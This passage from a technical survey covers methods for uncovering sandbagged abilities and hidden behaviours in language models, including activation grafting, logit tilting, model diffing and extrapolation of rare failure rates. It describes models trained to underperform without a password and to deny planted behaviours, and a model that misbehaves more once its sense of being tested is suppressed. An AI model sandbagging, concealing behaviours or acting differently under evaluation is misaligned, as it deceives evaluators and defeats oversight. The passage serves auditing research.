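Le and colleagues recover hidden answers by editing the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass along as it processes text. Their method, called reference-grafting, has five steps:

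1. Run some questions through the model both honestly and while it sandbags, for example with and without the password, and record the activations.
2. At each of the middle and later layers, subtract the average sandbagging activation from the average honest one. This gives a direction, v.
3. Measure how far along v the honest activations lie on average. Call this number t.
4. Choose a few layers, usually five, where the edit brings the model's answers closest to its honest ones.
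5. On new questions, without the password, move the activations at those layers to t along v and leave everything else unchanged.

In symbols, with h as the activation and v scaled to length 1, the edit is

new h = h − (h · v)v + t v

Because t is the same for every question, it can't contain the answer to any particular one. If the edit raises the score on new questions, the knowledge must have been in the model under test. A higher score under reversed amplification doesn't show this, because each answer could have come from the earlier model.

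The study compared several methods on the eleven password-locked models, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The questions were grade-school science, and the table gives the share of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores that each method closed:

| Method | Share of gap recovered, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Reference-grafting | 94% to 101% |
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% |
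| Moving activations to zero along v | 6% to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0% to 3% |
| Grafting along a random direction | 0% to 1% |

Grafting did as well as fine-tuning without changing any weights. Moving the activations to zero was unreliable because the locks had a threshold. On one small Qwen model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activations had moved about 61% of the way to their honest position, and then rose steeply. Logit amplification has no such threshold for a single token. In the 60% and 25% example, reversing half of the suppression (α = −0.5) raises the probability from 25% to 41%.

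Grafting also recovered 99% of the gap in the model trained by reinforcement learning. In password-locked models that answered programming problems, it recovered at least 92% of the gap for each of three models specialised in code, but only 39% for a general one.

It failed on models with an extra defence called circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal representations whenever the password is missing. On one such model, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored only the answer letter. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was 35%.

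The first step is the main obstacle in practice, because a real evaluator has no password to make the model behave honestly. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging runs. Pairs from a harmless subject, grade-school science, recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. When they estimated the direction without the password, recovery dropped to about 28%.

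The pairs also have to involve the same kind of sandbagging as the model being tested. A direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock, so an evaluator can't learn the direction by telling the model to sandbag and then use it to undo a trained lock.

### Switching off attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for sandbagging in the attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They measured which heads' activity varied together across questions and sorted the heads into groups. When a model sandbagged, heads became less connected to the rest of their group. This happened in all four models tested and with all four grouping methods. They then switched off the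 heads that had lost the most connections.

In most of their experiments, a prompt told the model to underperform. Llama-3.3-70B scored 16.5% on MMLU under such a prompt and 20% when the researchers added five worked examples. Also switching off the selected heads raised the score to 47%. A version that used correct answers to train small adjustments to those heads reached 77%. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains far more parameters, averaged 74% and varied much more from run to run.

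Success on models prompted to underperform is weak evidence that a method will work on models trained to do so. Adding noise to the weights raised Qwen3-32B from 27% to 56% on MMLU when it was prompted to underperform, but noise had almost no effect on the eleven password-locked models above.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models, and chose the heads without using the password:

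| Accuracy (%) | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 16 | 16 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52 | 52 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 |
| Five worked examples, selected heads off | 58 | 53 |

The trained adjustments clearly beat fine-tuning here, but putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well. With those examples in the prompt, switching off the heads added only about one point.

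The poor results for fine-tuning seem to conflict with the 90% or more in the grafting study. One likely reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues mention budgets of four and sixteen demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. A score of 18% after fine-tuning is also below chance, so if the answers were valid, the lock was probably still working. An evaluator who concluded from that score that the model lacked the knowledge would be wrong.

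### Choosing a reference model without an honest checkpoint

The ideal reference model for undoing suppression is identical to the model under test, except that it doesn't suppress the ability. An evaluator who had such a model could test it directly, so amplification is more interesting when the available reference is flawed.

One possibility is a checkpoint from partway through the suppression. Suppose the probability of a right answer fell from 60% to 40% and then to 25%, and only the last two checkpoints survive. Reversing the difference between them at α = −2 gives 57%, which is higher than either surviving model and close to the original 60%. But α = −3 gives 73%, and an evaluator with only the two surviving models couldn't tell which α is right, so reversal could reveal that an ability exists but would measure it poorly.

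The evaluator could then use the reversed model to write solutions, check them automatically, and fine-tune the suppressed model on a correct one. The suppressed model's own score afterwards would be better evidence of a hidden capability than the amplified model's score, because a single demonstration usually can't teach a whole skill. This might help with tasks too hard for people to demonstrate, where Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable.

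A checkpoint from before the model learned the skill makes a worse reference. If the same training taught the skill and its suppression, a negative α removes both and a positive α strengthens both.

The auditing games are a harder case. The rules barred the blue team from identifying the original 70-billion-parameter Llama, so it could trust only the small Llama that Cedar imitated. Cedar had learned to match that model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and a closer match leaves less difference to amplify.

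The match is presumably imperfect, though, so the difference between the two models might reveal the larger model's remaining knowledge, mixed with random imitation errors. Here α should be positive because the reference is the weaker model.

Taylor and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could amplify the difference between locked Cedar and the small Llama at several strengths and see whether the score approaches the one Cedar reaches with its password. Yew would be a good control for errors in the setup because it computes the same thing as the small Llama, so its score should not change at any α. Amplification might also raise Cedar's score just by making its likely tokens likelier, so the experiment should include Cedar at a lower temperature for comparison. If the amplified score were clearly higher than the low-temperature score, the extra ability would almost certainly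 be Cedar's, because the only other model involved is weaker.

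## Logit differences in automated audits

An evaluator who tests for sandbagging knows which ability to look for, but an auditor often starts with the broader question of whether a model has any undesirable behaviour that its ordinary answers don't show. Developers have begun to automate this search by having one language model question another. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use logit differences to help with the search, though they don't always amplify them as Goodfire did.

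### Contrasts made by prompts

Logit amplification needs two sets of scores for the same next token, but both can come from one model. A model's scores depend on the preceding text, so an evaluator can run the model twice with different instructions and amplify the difference.

*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) applies this to system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The method compares the logits under a system prompt with those under the default one. At α = 0 the model follows the prompt as usual, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. The researchers tested it on five model families, with tasks such as following instructions and playing a role.

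Chain-of-thought difference amplification, from a 2025 NeurIPS workshop, contrasts two lines of reasoning, such as one that stresses checking the facts and one that stresses pleasing the reader, and amplifies the difference they make to the answer. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* applied the method to a base model and a domain-adapted version, using benchmarks of safety and factual coherence. By default, the model refused to give unethical advice or promote pseudoscience, but it wrote detailed misinformation when a prompt gave it a specific persona. This happened even without amplification, so the finding supports testing models with personas more than it supports amplifying their logits.

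A small guide model might itself have supplied the ability. Using only one model rules that out, but the prompt could still have supplied the behaviour. If one line of reasoning in the prompt already argues for a harmful conclusion, the amplified answer may show only that the model can continue an argument.

### Tilting the output towards a described behaviour

Adrians Skapars and Edoardo Manino faced this problem when they developed *BLOOM-WILT*. It extends BLOOM, an auditing pipeline that starts from a short description of a behaviour. An auditor model writes scenarios in which the behaviour might appear, plays the user in a conversation with the target model, and scores each transcript from 0 to 10.

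WILT makes two changes. The auditor revises its approach after seeing how earlier conversations scored, and a procedure called LogitTilt changes how the target's tokens are drawn. At each token, LogitTilt runs the target once normally and once with a system prompt that tells it to show the behaviour. The second run usually also gets a prefill, a short phrase that opens the answer as if the model had already agreed. LogitTilt then combines the two:

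tilted score = log(ordinary probability) + β × log(prompted probability)

At β = 0 the target behaves normally.

Suppose only two openings are possible, and the harmful one has a probability of 1% in the ordinary run and 90% in the prompted run. Its ordinary odds are 1/99 and its prompted odds are 9, so at β = 1.5 its tilted odds are 1/99 × 9^1.5, or about 0.27, which is a probability of 21%.

LogitTilt adds the two log-probabilities, so it favours tokens that are reasonably likely in both runs. Amplification subtracts one from the other, which can boost a token that is very unlikely in both runs if it is much more likely in one than in the other. LogitTilt also excludes any token with an ordinary probability below 1 in 10,000.

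Dividing the tilted scores by 1 + β gives a weighted average of the two runs' log-probabilities. At β = 1.5, the prompted run has 60% of the weight. This corresponds to α = −0.6 in the notation used for amplification, with the ordinary run as the starting model and the prompted run as the reference. LogitTilt therefore interpolates between the two runs, then sharpens the result as a temperature of 0.4 would.

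Skapars and Manino tested four small chat models, with three to five billion parameters, on eight behaviours, including racial bias, self-harm encouragement, strategic deception and, as a harmless control, bringing up goblins in unrelated conversations. Each behaviour had 100 three-turn scenarios. For each scenario, the baseline kept the highest-scoring of eight ordinary conversations, while WILT used five tilted ones, which took about as much computing time.

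WILT scored higher than the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. On self-harm encouragement by Qwen3.5-4B, WILT raised the average score from 51% to 100%, and LogitTilt alone reached 99.5%. These are judge scores for selected conversations, so 51% means an average of 5.1 out of 10, not that the ordinary model encourages self-harm in half of its conversations.

The scores also depend on the judge, which was the same model that wrote the scenarios and played the user. When Skapars and Manino had Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluate the transcripts instead, LogitTilt and WILT still led every other method by about 40 points.

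### Probability under the unmodified model

A high score could simply mean that the model followed the hidden system prompt. Qwen3.5-4B scored 99% on self-harm encouragement when all its tokens came from the prompted run. Few people would call that a hidden behaviour, since the model was told to do it.

Skapars and Manino therefore also checked how probable the elicited text was under the unmodified target, without the system prompt or prefill. They looked up the probability that the ordinary run gave to each token and averaged these in two ways. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes the corresponding root, is more sensitive to very unlikely tokens than the arithmetic mean. The results for self-harm encouragement, with five rounds per scenario, were:

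| How tokens were drawn | Behaviour score | Arithmetic mean probability | Geometric mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 46.8% | 51.4% | 27.8% |
| Prompted run | 99.0% | 41.1% | 13.4% |
| Prompted run, very unlikely tokens excluded | 100.0% | 48.3% | 24.2% |
| LogitTilt, β = 1.5 | 99.5% | 54.4% | 37.1% |
| LogitTilt with the sharpening offset | 97.6% | 51.6% | 31.7% |

Text from the prompted run is clearly less probable under the ordinary model than the model's own text, while LogitTilt's text is at least as probable. Part of the high probability of LogitTilt's text comes from sharpening, which would raise the average for any text. Raising the temperature to offset the sharpening removed nearly all of the increase in the arithmetic mean but lowered the behaviour score by only two points.

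The researchers tuned β to keep the probability close to the baseline's, and chose among the five rounds partly for the same reason, so the match in probabilities is unsurprising. The informative result is how high the behaviour score could go under that constraint.

This check can rule out one kind of artifact. If the ordinary model gave the elicited text a negligible probability, the text would be evidence mainly about the system prompt. A text that passes at least consists of steps the ordinary model might take.

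But an average over tokens is a poor measure of how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose a 250-token answer has a geometric mean probability of 37.1%. Changing one token's probability from 40% to 0.1% makes the answer 400 times rarer but lowers the mean only to 36.2%. That token might determine whether the model refuses or complies. Excluding tokens with a probability below 1 in 10,000 doesn't solve this, because two tokens at that limit are enough to reduce a sequence's probability to 1 in 100 million or less.

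Ordinary sampling shows more directly how often a behaviour occurs, and Skapars and Manino's counts confirm that the behaviour scores are a poor guide to this frequency. On Qwen3.5-4B, tilting raised the score for political bias by 48 points and the score for self-harm encouragement by 44, but matching one tilted sample took 63 ordinary samples for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

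In the ordinary audit, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on self-harm encouragement, dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions, but under WILT the two looked equally unsafe. Skapars and Manino assume that WILT more accurately reflects worst-case behaviour because it finds more examples. The ordinary difference is still relevant to a developer who wants to know how often users will encounter the behaviour, since a model that produces it once in 900 attempts is safer in practice than one that produces it once in ten.

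Tilting also fails when the prompted run gives no useful signal. No method raised Gemma-4-E4B above 50% on self-harm encouragement, possibly because it sometimes refused even with the eliciting prompt. A low score could therefore mean either that the behaviour is rare or that the model refused despite the prompt.

The logit difference also has to come from a suitable model. Skapars and Manino added the difference between a prompted and an unprompted 2B model to the 4B model's ordinary logits, much as ThinkLogit does with a small tuned guide model. This scored 22.0%, less than half the 4B model's score without steering.

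### Auditing without a description of the behaviour

LogitTilt can only search for behaviours that someone has described. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that start without a description. It uses 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from transcripts that demonstrate it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess when asked.

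This second round of training complicates amplification. An auditor would want to amplify only the behaviour, but a positive α may also amplify the denials.

One way to separate a hidden behaviour from its concealment is to edit the model's weights. In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, researchers used singular value decomposition to keep only the largest component of each matrix of weight changes, hoping that it would hold the behaviour and that the smaller components would hold the concealment. They then asked the edited model 15 questions that invited it to confess. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the audit succeeded if one was right.

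The success rate was 85% to 98% for models trained on documents but 18% to 38% for those trained on transcripts. Ordinary prompting succeeded about 40% of the time on the transcript models, so the edit didn't help with those models.

The gap probably comes from differences in how well the models could report their own behaviour. Before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Undoing the concealment can at best restore those confessions. A model that has learned a behaviour from examples may show it reliably without being able to describe it, in which case asking about its habits will not reveal the behaviour.

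*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a 2026 ICML workshop, compares this method with adversarial decoding, which is closer to Goodfire's technique. Adversarial decoding amplifies the logit difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference to make tokens related to the hidden behaviour more likely to be sampled, since their probability is normally too low. The researchers call it a black-box method because it needs only the logits, not the weights or internal activations.

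They report that adversarial decoding matched the weight edit's performance on AuditBench. On that benchmark, the edit greatly improved on earlier methods for document-trained models but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. Matching the edit from logits alone would be useful because an auditor may be allowed to see a model's output probabilities but not its weights.

Adversarial decoding also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning suppresses safety-relevant tokens in a way that amplification can undo.

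Another possible explanation is that a safety prompt presumably makes a model more guarded, so subtracting the logits produced with that prompt would push the output towards admitting faults, whether or not the model has them. Running the same test on a model with no planted behaviour would show how often false admissions occur.

A related problem with the SVD experiment's success rate is that the auditor gets ten guesses, so a successful audit can include nine wrong answers. The score doesn't measure whether the auditor could pick out the right one. Since some AuditBench behaviours are varieties of flattery, an auditor could also include flattery in every list and sometimes be right by luck. A real audit would need a second step to test each guess.

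### Reading the difference without sampling from it

An auditor can also look at the logit differences directly and generate no amplified text at all. Kocher and colleagues do this in Diff Mining. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Take about 1,000 passages of general web text and run both the fine-tuned model and its base on the first 30 tokens of each.
2. At every position, subtract the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's.
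3. Record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists across all positions, and report the 100 most frequent.

If a model has been fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, "cake" may appear near the top even though the passages are unrelated to baking.

Diff Mining avoids having to choose α because the size of a logit difference doesn't depend on how likely the token is. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in 10 billion to one in 100 million. Amplification would need α = 3 to bring it to 1%, and at that strength the text may already be incoherent. Diff Mining counts the full hundredfold increase without amplification. A random change at one position matters little, because a token has to rise at many positions to reach the final list.

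It also takes little compute. The 30,000 positions equal 120 answers of 250 tokens each, and the models don't have to generate the text one token at a time because it already exists.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, which compares the models' internal activations. They used models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, and mixed in up to two parts of ordinary pretraining data for each part of fine-tuning data to make the subject harder to detect. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every mixing ratio. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 also identified the subject better with Diff Mining's token list than with the other method's results.

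A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these claims. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, and one claim was that reward models penalise a certain feature of the Kotlin programming language. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and another claim was that they prefer recipes that include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The weight edit did much worse on a model with the same 52 biases. The agent identified none when the edit kept only the largest component, and three of a possible ten when it kept two or three.

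The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agent had to state the bias correctly, while Diff Mining only had to list a related word. Someone who has the answers can easily connect "Kotlin" to the right claim, but an auditor without them would learn only that something about Kotlin had changed. Some of the matches are also loose. Kocher and colleagues connect "math" to a claim about reassuring users that mathematics is difficult, but many kinds of fine-tuning could promote that word.

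The choice of text also affects what the method finds. One of the claims was that reward models prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word, and tokens for colours appeared when the passages were in Spanish or several languages. Arithmetic word problems revealed another claim, about writing probabilities as odds. The method could therefore miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual context if the passages never resemble that context.

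When fine-tuning covers several subjects, a single list of tokens mixes them. Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to separate the list into groups of tokens that tend to rise in the same places. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, this produced separate groups for baking and code. A third group consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. Training had caused this difference, but it was unrelated to what the model had been taught, so even a consistent difference can be a distraction.

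### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Models needed | What the auditor supplies | Result | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought difference | one | two lines of reasoning | amplified answers | behaviours that neither line of reasoning affects |
| LogitTilt | one | a description of the behaviour | conversations showing it | behaviours nobody described, or that the model refuses even when prompted |
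| Adversarial decoding | the audited model and a reference | questions | amplified answers | behaviours learned from examples |
| Diff Mining | fine-tuned model and its base | general text | a list of words | behaviours without distinctive words |

Diff Mining and LogitTilt could work well together. If "chocolate" appeared near the top of Diff Mining's list, the auditor could describe several behaviours that might explain it and use LogitTilt to look for examples of each. Ordinary sampling would then show whether the model does the same thing without LogitTilt. The combination would be less useful for finding hidden capabilities, because a model with a hidden improvement in mathematics might differ from its base mainly in words like "wait" and "therefore", which many kinds of reasoning training make more likely. The auditor would still have to give the model problems and check its answers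 to find out what it can do.

### A developer's use of amplification

At least one developer, Anthropic, has published an evaluation that used logit amplification. In it, the amplified Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked more often than the ordinary model that it was being tested.

In follow-up experiments, Anthropic identified directions in the unamplified model's activations that seemed to represent ideas such as "this is fictional" or "this is a test", and suppressed them while the model worked through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. Without suppression, the model misbehaved in none of them. With some of these directions suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random directions of the same size led to no misconduct.

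This is stronger evidence than the amplified transcripts because it shows that changing these representations changes what Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Other explanations are still possible, and Anthropic suggests that in one case the intervention may simply have impaired the model's reasoning. The effect also varied between tests, and suppressing the same kinds of directions never led to misconduct in a set of scenarios about financial crime.

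## Estimating the real rate from amplified samples

Amplification can show an auditor that a model sometimes misbehaves, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also needs to know how often. As Goodfire warned, the amplified rate is higher than the real rate. Two methods from 2026 estimate the real rate by measuring the behaviour under amplification, where it is common enough to count, and extrapolating to the unamplified model, where it is too rare.

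### Fitting a line to the log rate

Extrapolation needs a quantity that changes predictably with α. The log-odds between two tokens change this way, but the logarithm of the rate for whole answers doesn't necessarily. Pernice and Aranguri found that for harmful answers the log rate changed almost linearly as long as the rate was not close to 1, and in May 2026 they turned this finding into a method called logit path extrapolation.

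They wanted to know how often Qwen 3 4B complies with a given harmful request. The method mixes its logits with those of a less safety-trained variant:

1. Start with a mixture of 95% Qwen 3 4B and 5% variant, and sample 10 answers. Increase the variant's share by 5 points at a time until at least half of the answers comply.
2. Go back towards Qwen 3 4B, sampling up to 100 answers from each mixture, and stop when none of them comply.
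3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, using only rates below 50%, and extend it to the unmixed Qwen 3 4B.

Suppose 30% of answers comply when the variant's share is 50%, and 3% comply when its share is 35%. The rate falls tenfold over those 15 points, and extending that trend to a share of zero gives a rate of about 1 in 7,000. At that rate, a hundred ordinary rollouts would almost certainly include no compliant answers.

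### What the thirty-fold saving measures

Pernice and Aranguri report that their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. They started with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and kept those that Qwen 3 4B refused in all 100 attempts. They then separated the requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 rollouts from those it never complied with, and tested how well each method could tell the groups apart.

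They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 100 rollouts per mixture throughout, logit path extrapolation needed 20 times fewer rollouts than ordinary sampling to reach the same AUROC. With only 10 per mixture for the initial search, it needed 28 times fewer, and varying the number used for the fit brought this to 30 times fewer.

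AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The result shows that the method finds the riskier requests efficiently, but not that the estimated rates are accurate. The two groups also overlap, because a request with a true compliance rate of 1 in 200,000 has a 39% chance of landing in the first group. Each mixed rollout runs two models, so 30 times fewer rollouts means about 15 times less computation.

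### Importance sampling

Logit path extrapolation also beat importance sampling, an older technique for estimating rare events. Importance sampling draws answers from a model that misbehaves often, then gives each bad answer a weight to correct for how much more often that model writes it:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over bad answers of (probability under the tested model / probability under the sampling model)

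Suppose the tested model complies with a request once in 100,000 tries and the sampling model complies once in ten. A thousand samples contain about 100 compliant answers, with an average weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is right, provided the sampling model can produce every answer the tested model can. But a single estimate may be far off. Suppose most of the tested model's compliance consists of one answer, which it gives 9 times in a million and the sampling model gives only 20 times in a million. About 98% of batches of 1,000 samples will not include that answer, and their estimates will be much too low. In the other 2%, the answer has a weight of 9/20, or 0.45, and makes the estimate about 45 times too high.

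The choice of sampling model is therefore crucial. Pernice and Aranguri's baseline sampled directly from the less safe variant. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues built their sampling models more carefully, by shifting the tested model's internal activations towards harmful answers. They used a small trial on 10% of the requests to choose how strong the shift should be, how much of the original model's probabilities to mix back in, and after how many tokens to switch to the original model. For each model, the chosen settings gave lower error than the alternatives they tried, so Pernice and Aranguri's comparison shows only that their method beats a fairly simple form of importance sampling.

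Angell and colleagues tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary ones, and across their experiments the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it cannot show whether much smaller estimates are right. For example, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the request asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000.

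As that example suggests, a rate applies only to one exact wording of a request. To make predictions about untested requests, the researchers used the distribution of estimates across many requests. If a share F of requests have a harm rate no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. If F is 99%, for instance, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new requests exceeds the threshold. Estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests predicted this chance well for the remaining 70%. But the reworded requests all came from the same 309 originals, so requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

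### Choosing where to measure without labels

The second extrapolation method is ALE ("amplify, locate, estimate"), which Reichherzer and colleagues developed on failures in computer code and published in October 2026. In their running example, Qwen3-8B completes a Python function that compares two secret tokens, such as passwords. A plain equality test can take slightly longer when more characters match, so an attacker who times it can learn something about the secret. The researchers fine-tuned the model to use a safe comparison function instead. Two thousand rollouts from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, so ordinary sampling of that many rollouts can't show whether the fine-tuning helped.

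The "amplify" step moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. The original model is at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = −1, so positive values make the plain equality test more common.

The evaluator then has to choose one strength, α, at which to measure. If α is too low, there will be few failures to count, and if it is too high, the failure rate will be close to saturation, where its log is no longer linear in α. Pernice and Aranguri found a suitable range by labelling answers at many strengths. ALE instead uses the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original, which can be computed from the token probabilities without labelling any answers.

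This works because a large change in the failure rate requires a large divergence. If the ordinary failure rate is q and the amplified rate is P, the divergence over complete answers has to be at least

P × log(P/q) + (1 − P) × log((1 − P)/(1 − q))

For an ordinary failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the minimum is:

| Amplified failure rate | Minimum KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 nats |
| 10% | 0.83 nats |
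| 50% | 5.1 nats |
| 100% | 11.5 nats |

The minimum depends only on the two rates, not on which fine-tune produced the change. This helps explain why the failure curves of six fine-tunes of the same model roughly coincided when Reichherzer's team plotted them against KL divergence, even though three fine-tunes had trained the model towards the failure and three away from it.

The actual divergence also includes changes in which failures and which successes the model writes. ALE ignores these and attributes the whole divergence to the change in the failure rate. Under this assumption, the divergence stops growing at −log q once every answer fails, where q is the ordinary failure rate. A plateau at 11.5 nats would therefore suggest that q is about 1 in 100,000. With that value for q, the formula converts the divergence at each α into a rough failure rate.

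ALE uses the rough rates only to choose α. It samples 128 answers at each of 13 to 23 values of α and looks for stretches where the logarithm of the rough rate rises steadily, which by default means three consecutive intervals whose slopes differ by at most 10%. It then picks the highest α in the last such stretch, which was 4.5 in the running example. If amplification changes the model's style a lot, the rough rates will be distorted and ALE may choose a poor α, particularly when answers are long.

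### Getting the slope from the failures

The evaluator draws 1,024 new answers at the chosen strength and labels them. The share of failures gives the failure rate at that strength, but the line also needs a slope. Pernice and Aranguri get the slope from rates at several strengths, while ALE gets it from the token probabilities of the failures.

The failure rate is the total probability of all failing answers:

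P(α) = sum over failing answers y of p(y)

where p(y) is the probability of answer y at strength α. The derivative of p(y) equals p(y) times the derivative of log p(y). Differentiating the sum and dividing by P(α) therefore gives

slope of log P(α) = sum over failing answers y of [p(y) / P(α)] × [derivative of log p(y)]

The first bracket is the probability of getting y given that the answer failed. The second bracket, which statisticians call the score of y (unrelated to a benchmark score), measures how quickly y becomes more likely as α rises. The slope of the log failure rate is therefore the average score of the failures, and the evaluator can estimate it from the failures in the batch.

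For example, suppose there are two possible failing answers, one with a probability of 0.08 and a score of 1, and the other with a probability of 0.04 and a score of 2.5. Two thirds of failures are the first answer, so the average score among failures is 1.5. Adding up the changes directly gives the same result, because the total failure rate of 0.12 grows by 0.08 × 1 + 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.18 per unit of α, which is 1.5 times 0.12.

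An answer's score is a sum over its tokens. Each token contributes its log-probability in the original model minus its log-probability in the fine-tuned model, less the average of this difference over all the tokens the amplified model might have written instead. Amplified sampling already runs both models at every token, so calculating the score takes almost no extra computation.

### From 124 failures to a rate of 1 in 67,000

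In the running example, 124 of the 1,024 answers at α = 4.5 failed, which is 12.1%. Suppose their average score were 2, a figure chosen here for illustration. The estimated failure rate of the original model, 4.5 steps back, would be

0.121 × e^(−4.5 × 2) = 0.121 × e^(−9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^(−5)

or about 1 in 67,000. The fine-tuned model is another step back, so its estimate would be 0.121 × e^(−11), or about 1 in 500,000. One batch thus gives both rates, and would show that the fine-tuning had made the failure about seven times rarer.

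Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate over this distance. If the scores of individual failures had a standard deviation of 1, the average of 124 would have a standard error of 0.09, and an error of that size would change the estimate at α = 0 by a factor of 1.5. The uncertainty in the 12.1% adds an error of only about 9%.

The log rate may also not be linear in α. It flattens near saturation, so a slope measured there is too shallow and the extrapolated rate is too high. This effect is already noticeable at a rate of 12%. If the failure depended on a single token whose log-odds increased linearly with α, the slope of 2 at α = 4.5 would correspond to a true rate of about 1 in 200,000 for the original model, a third of the estimate.

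Having several kinds of failure bends the line the other way. The kinds that respond most to amplification make up more of the failures at high α, so the slope is steeper there than at lower α, and the extrapolated rate is too low. Reichherzer and colleagues show that the curvature at any point is the difference between two terms, one for each effect. They can estimate the curvature where they measure but not along the rest of the path, so they don't use it to correct the line. On short expressions like the running example, their estimates of the rate were about 9% too low on average, so neither effect clearly dominated.

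### Results on 41 targets

Reichherzer's team compared ALE with direct counts, some of which took 100,000 rollouts or more. They used 41 targets, each consisting of one model on one prompt. Of these, 29 were short expressions and 12 were complete functions from CWEval, a benchmark that runs code to test whether it is secure. The estimates for 37 targets were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the rarest failures occurred a few times in 100,000 rollouts. The other four targets were two short expressions and two functions. The estimate for one function was about eight times too low, and the estimate for the other was five times too high.

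With the same number of labelled answers as ALE, a line fitted to rates at four strengths had a median error of a factor of 2.11 on 32 short-expression targets, compared with 1.35 for ALE. Importance sampling with a carefully chosen α did best on short expressions, with a median error of a factor of 1.19 against ALE's 1.36, but it required 56,100 labels and ALE required 14,300. The two methods generated similar numbers of answers in total. ALE therefore saves labelling, which matters when people or a large model judge the answers. It matters less for the short expressions, which a simple parser labelled with very little computation.

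The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the α at which the evaluator measures. In one test, when the researchers raised α by 1 from the value ALE chose, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three. Importance sampling was less sensitive. All 35 of its estimates stayed within a factor of three when they raised α by 2. When they raised it by 3, one estimate was 283 times too low because the batch no longer contained the answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate.

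ALE therefore has a rule to give no estimate if more than half of the batch fails. The rule applied to one CWEval task, checking web addresses, where 698 of 1,024 amplified answers failed. Without it, the estimates for the task's two checkpoints would have been 11 and 71 times too high. The rule is sensible, but the researchers added it after they had obtained the direct count for this task. Counting both checkpoints as misses would change the result from 37 of 41 to 37 of 43.

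All 41 targets also had at least five failures in the direct count, so that there was something to check ALE's estimates against. These targets don't show how accurate ALE is for rarer failures, which an evaluator would most want to estimate. All of the experiments used versions of Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### When amplification raises the wrong form of a failure

After Pernice and Aranguri published their method, a commenter objected that the less safe model might misbehave differently from the tested one. Suppose the tested model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The less safe model often writes "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Mixing in more of the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so extending the line back to the tested model gives an estimate of 1 insult in a million answers, when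 the true rate is 11 in a million.

With enough rollouts, the evaluator would see the curve level off at 1 in 100,000 near the tested model. But the method is meant to avoid sampling at such low rates, so in practice the evaluator would see a straight line and have no reason to doubt it.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured something close to this on the CWEval functions. They define coverage as the share of failures in the direct count whose exact program also appears among the amplified failures. An evaluator can't know the coverage in advance, because it takes the direct count to calculate it. The table gives each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect:

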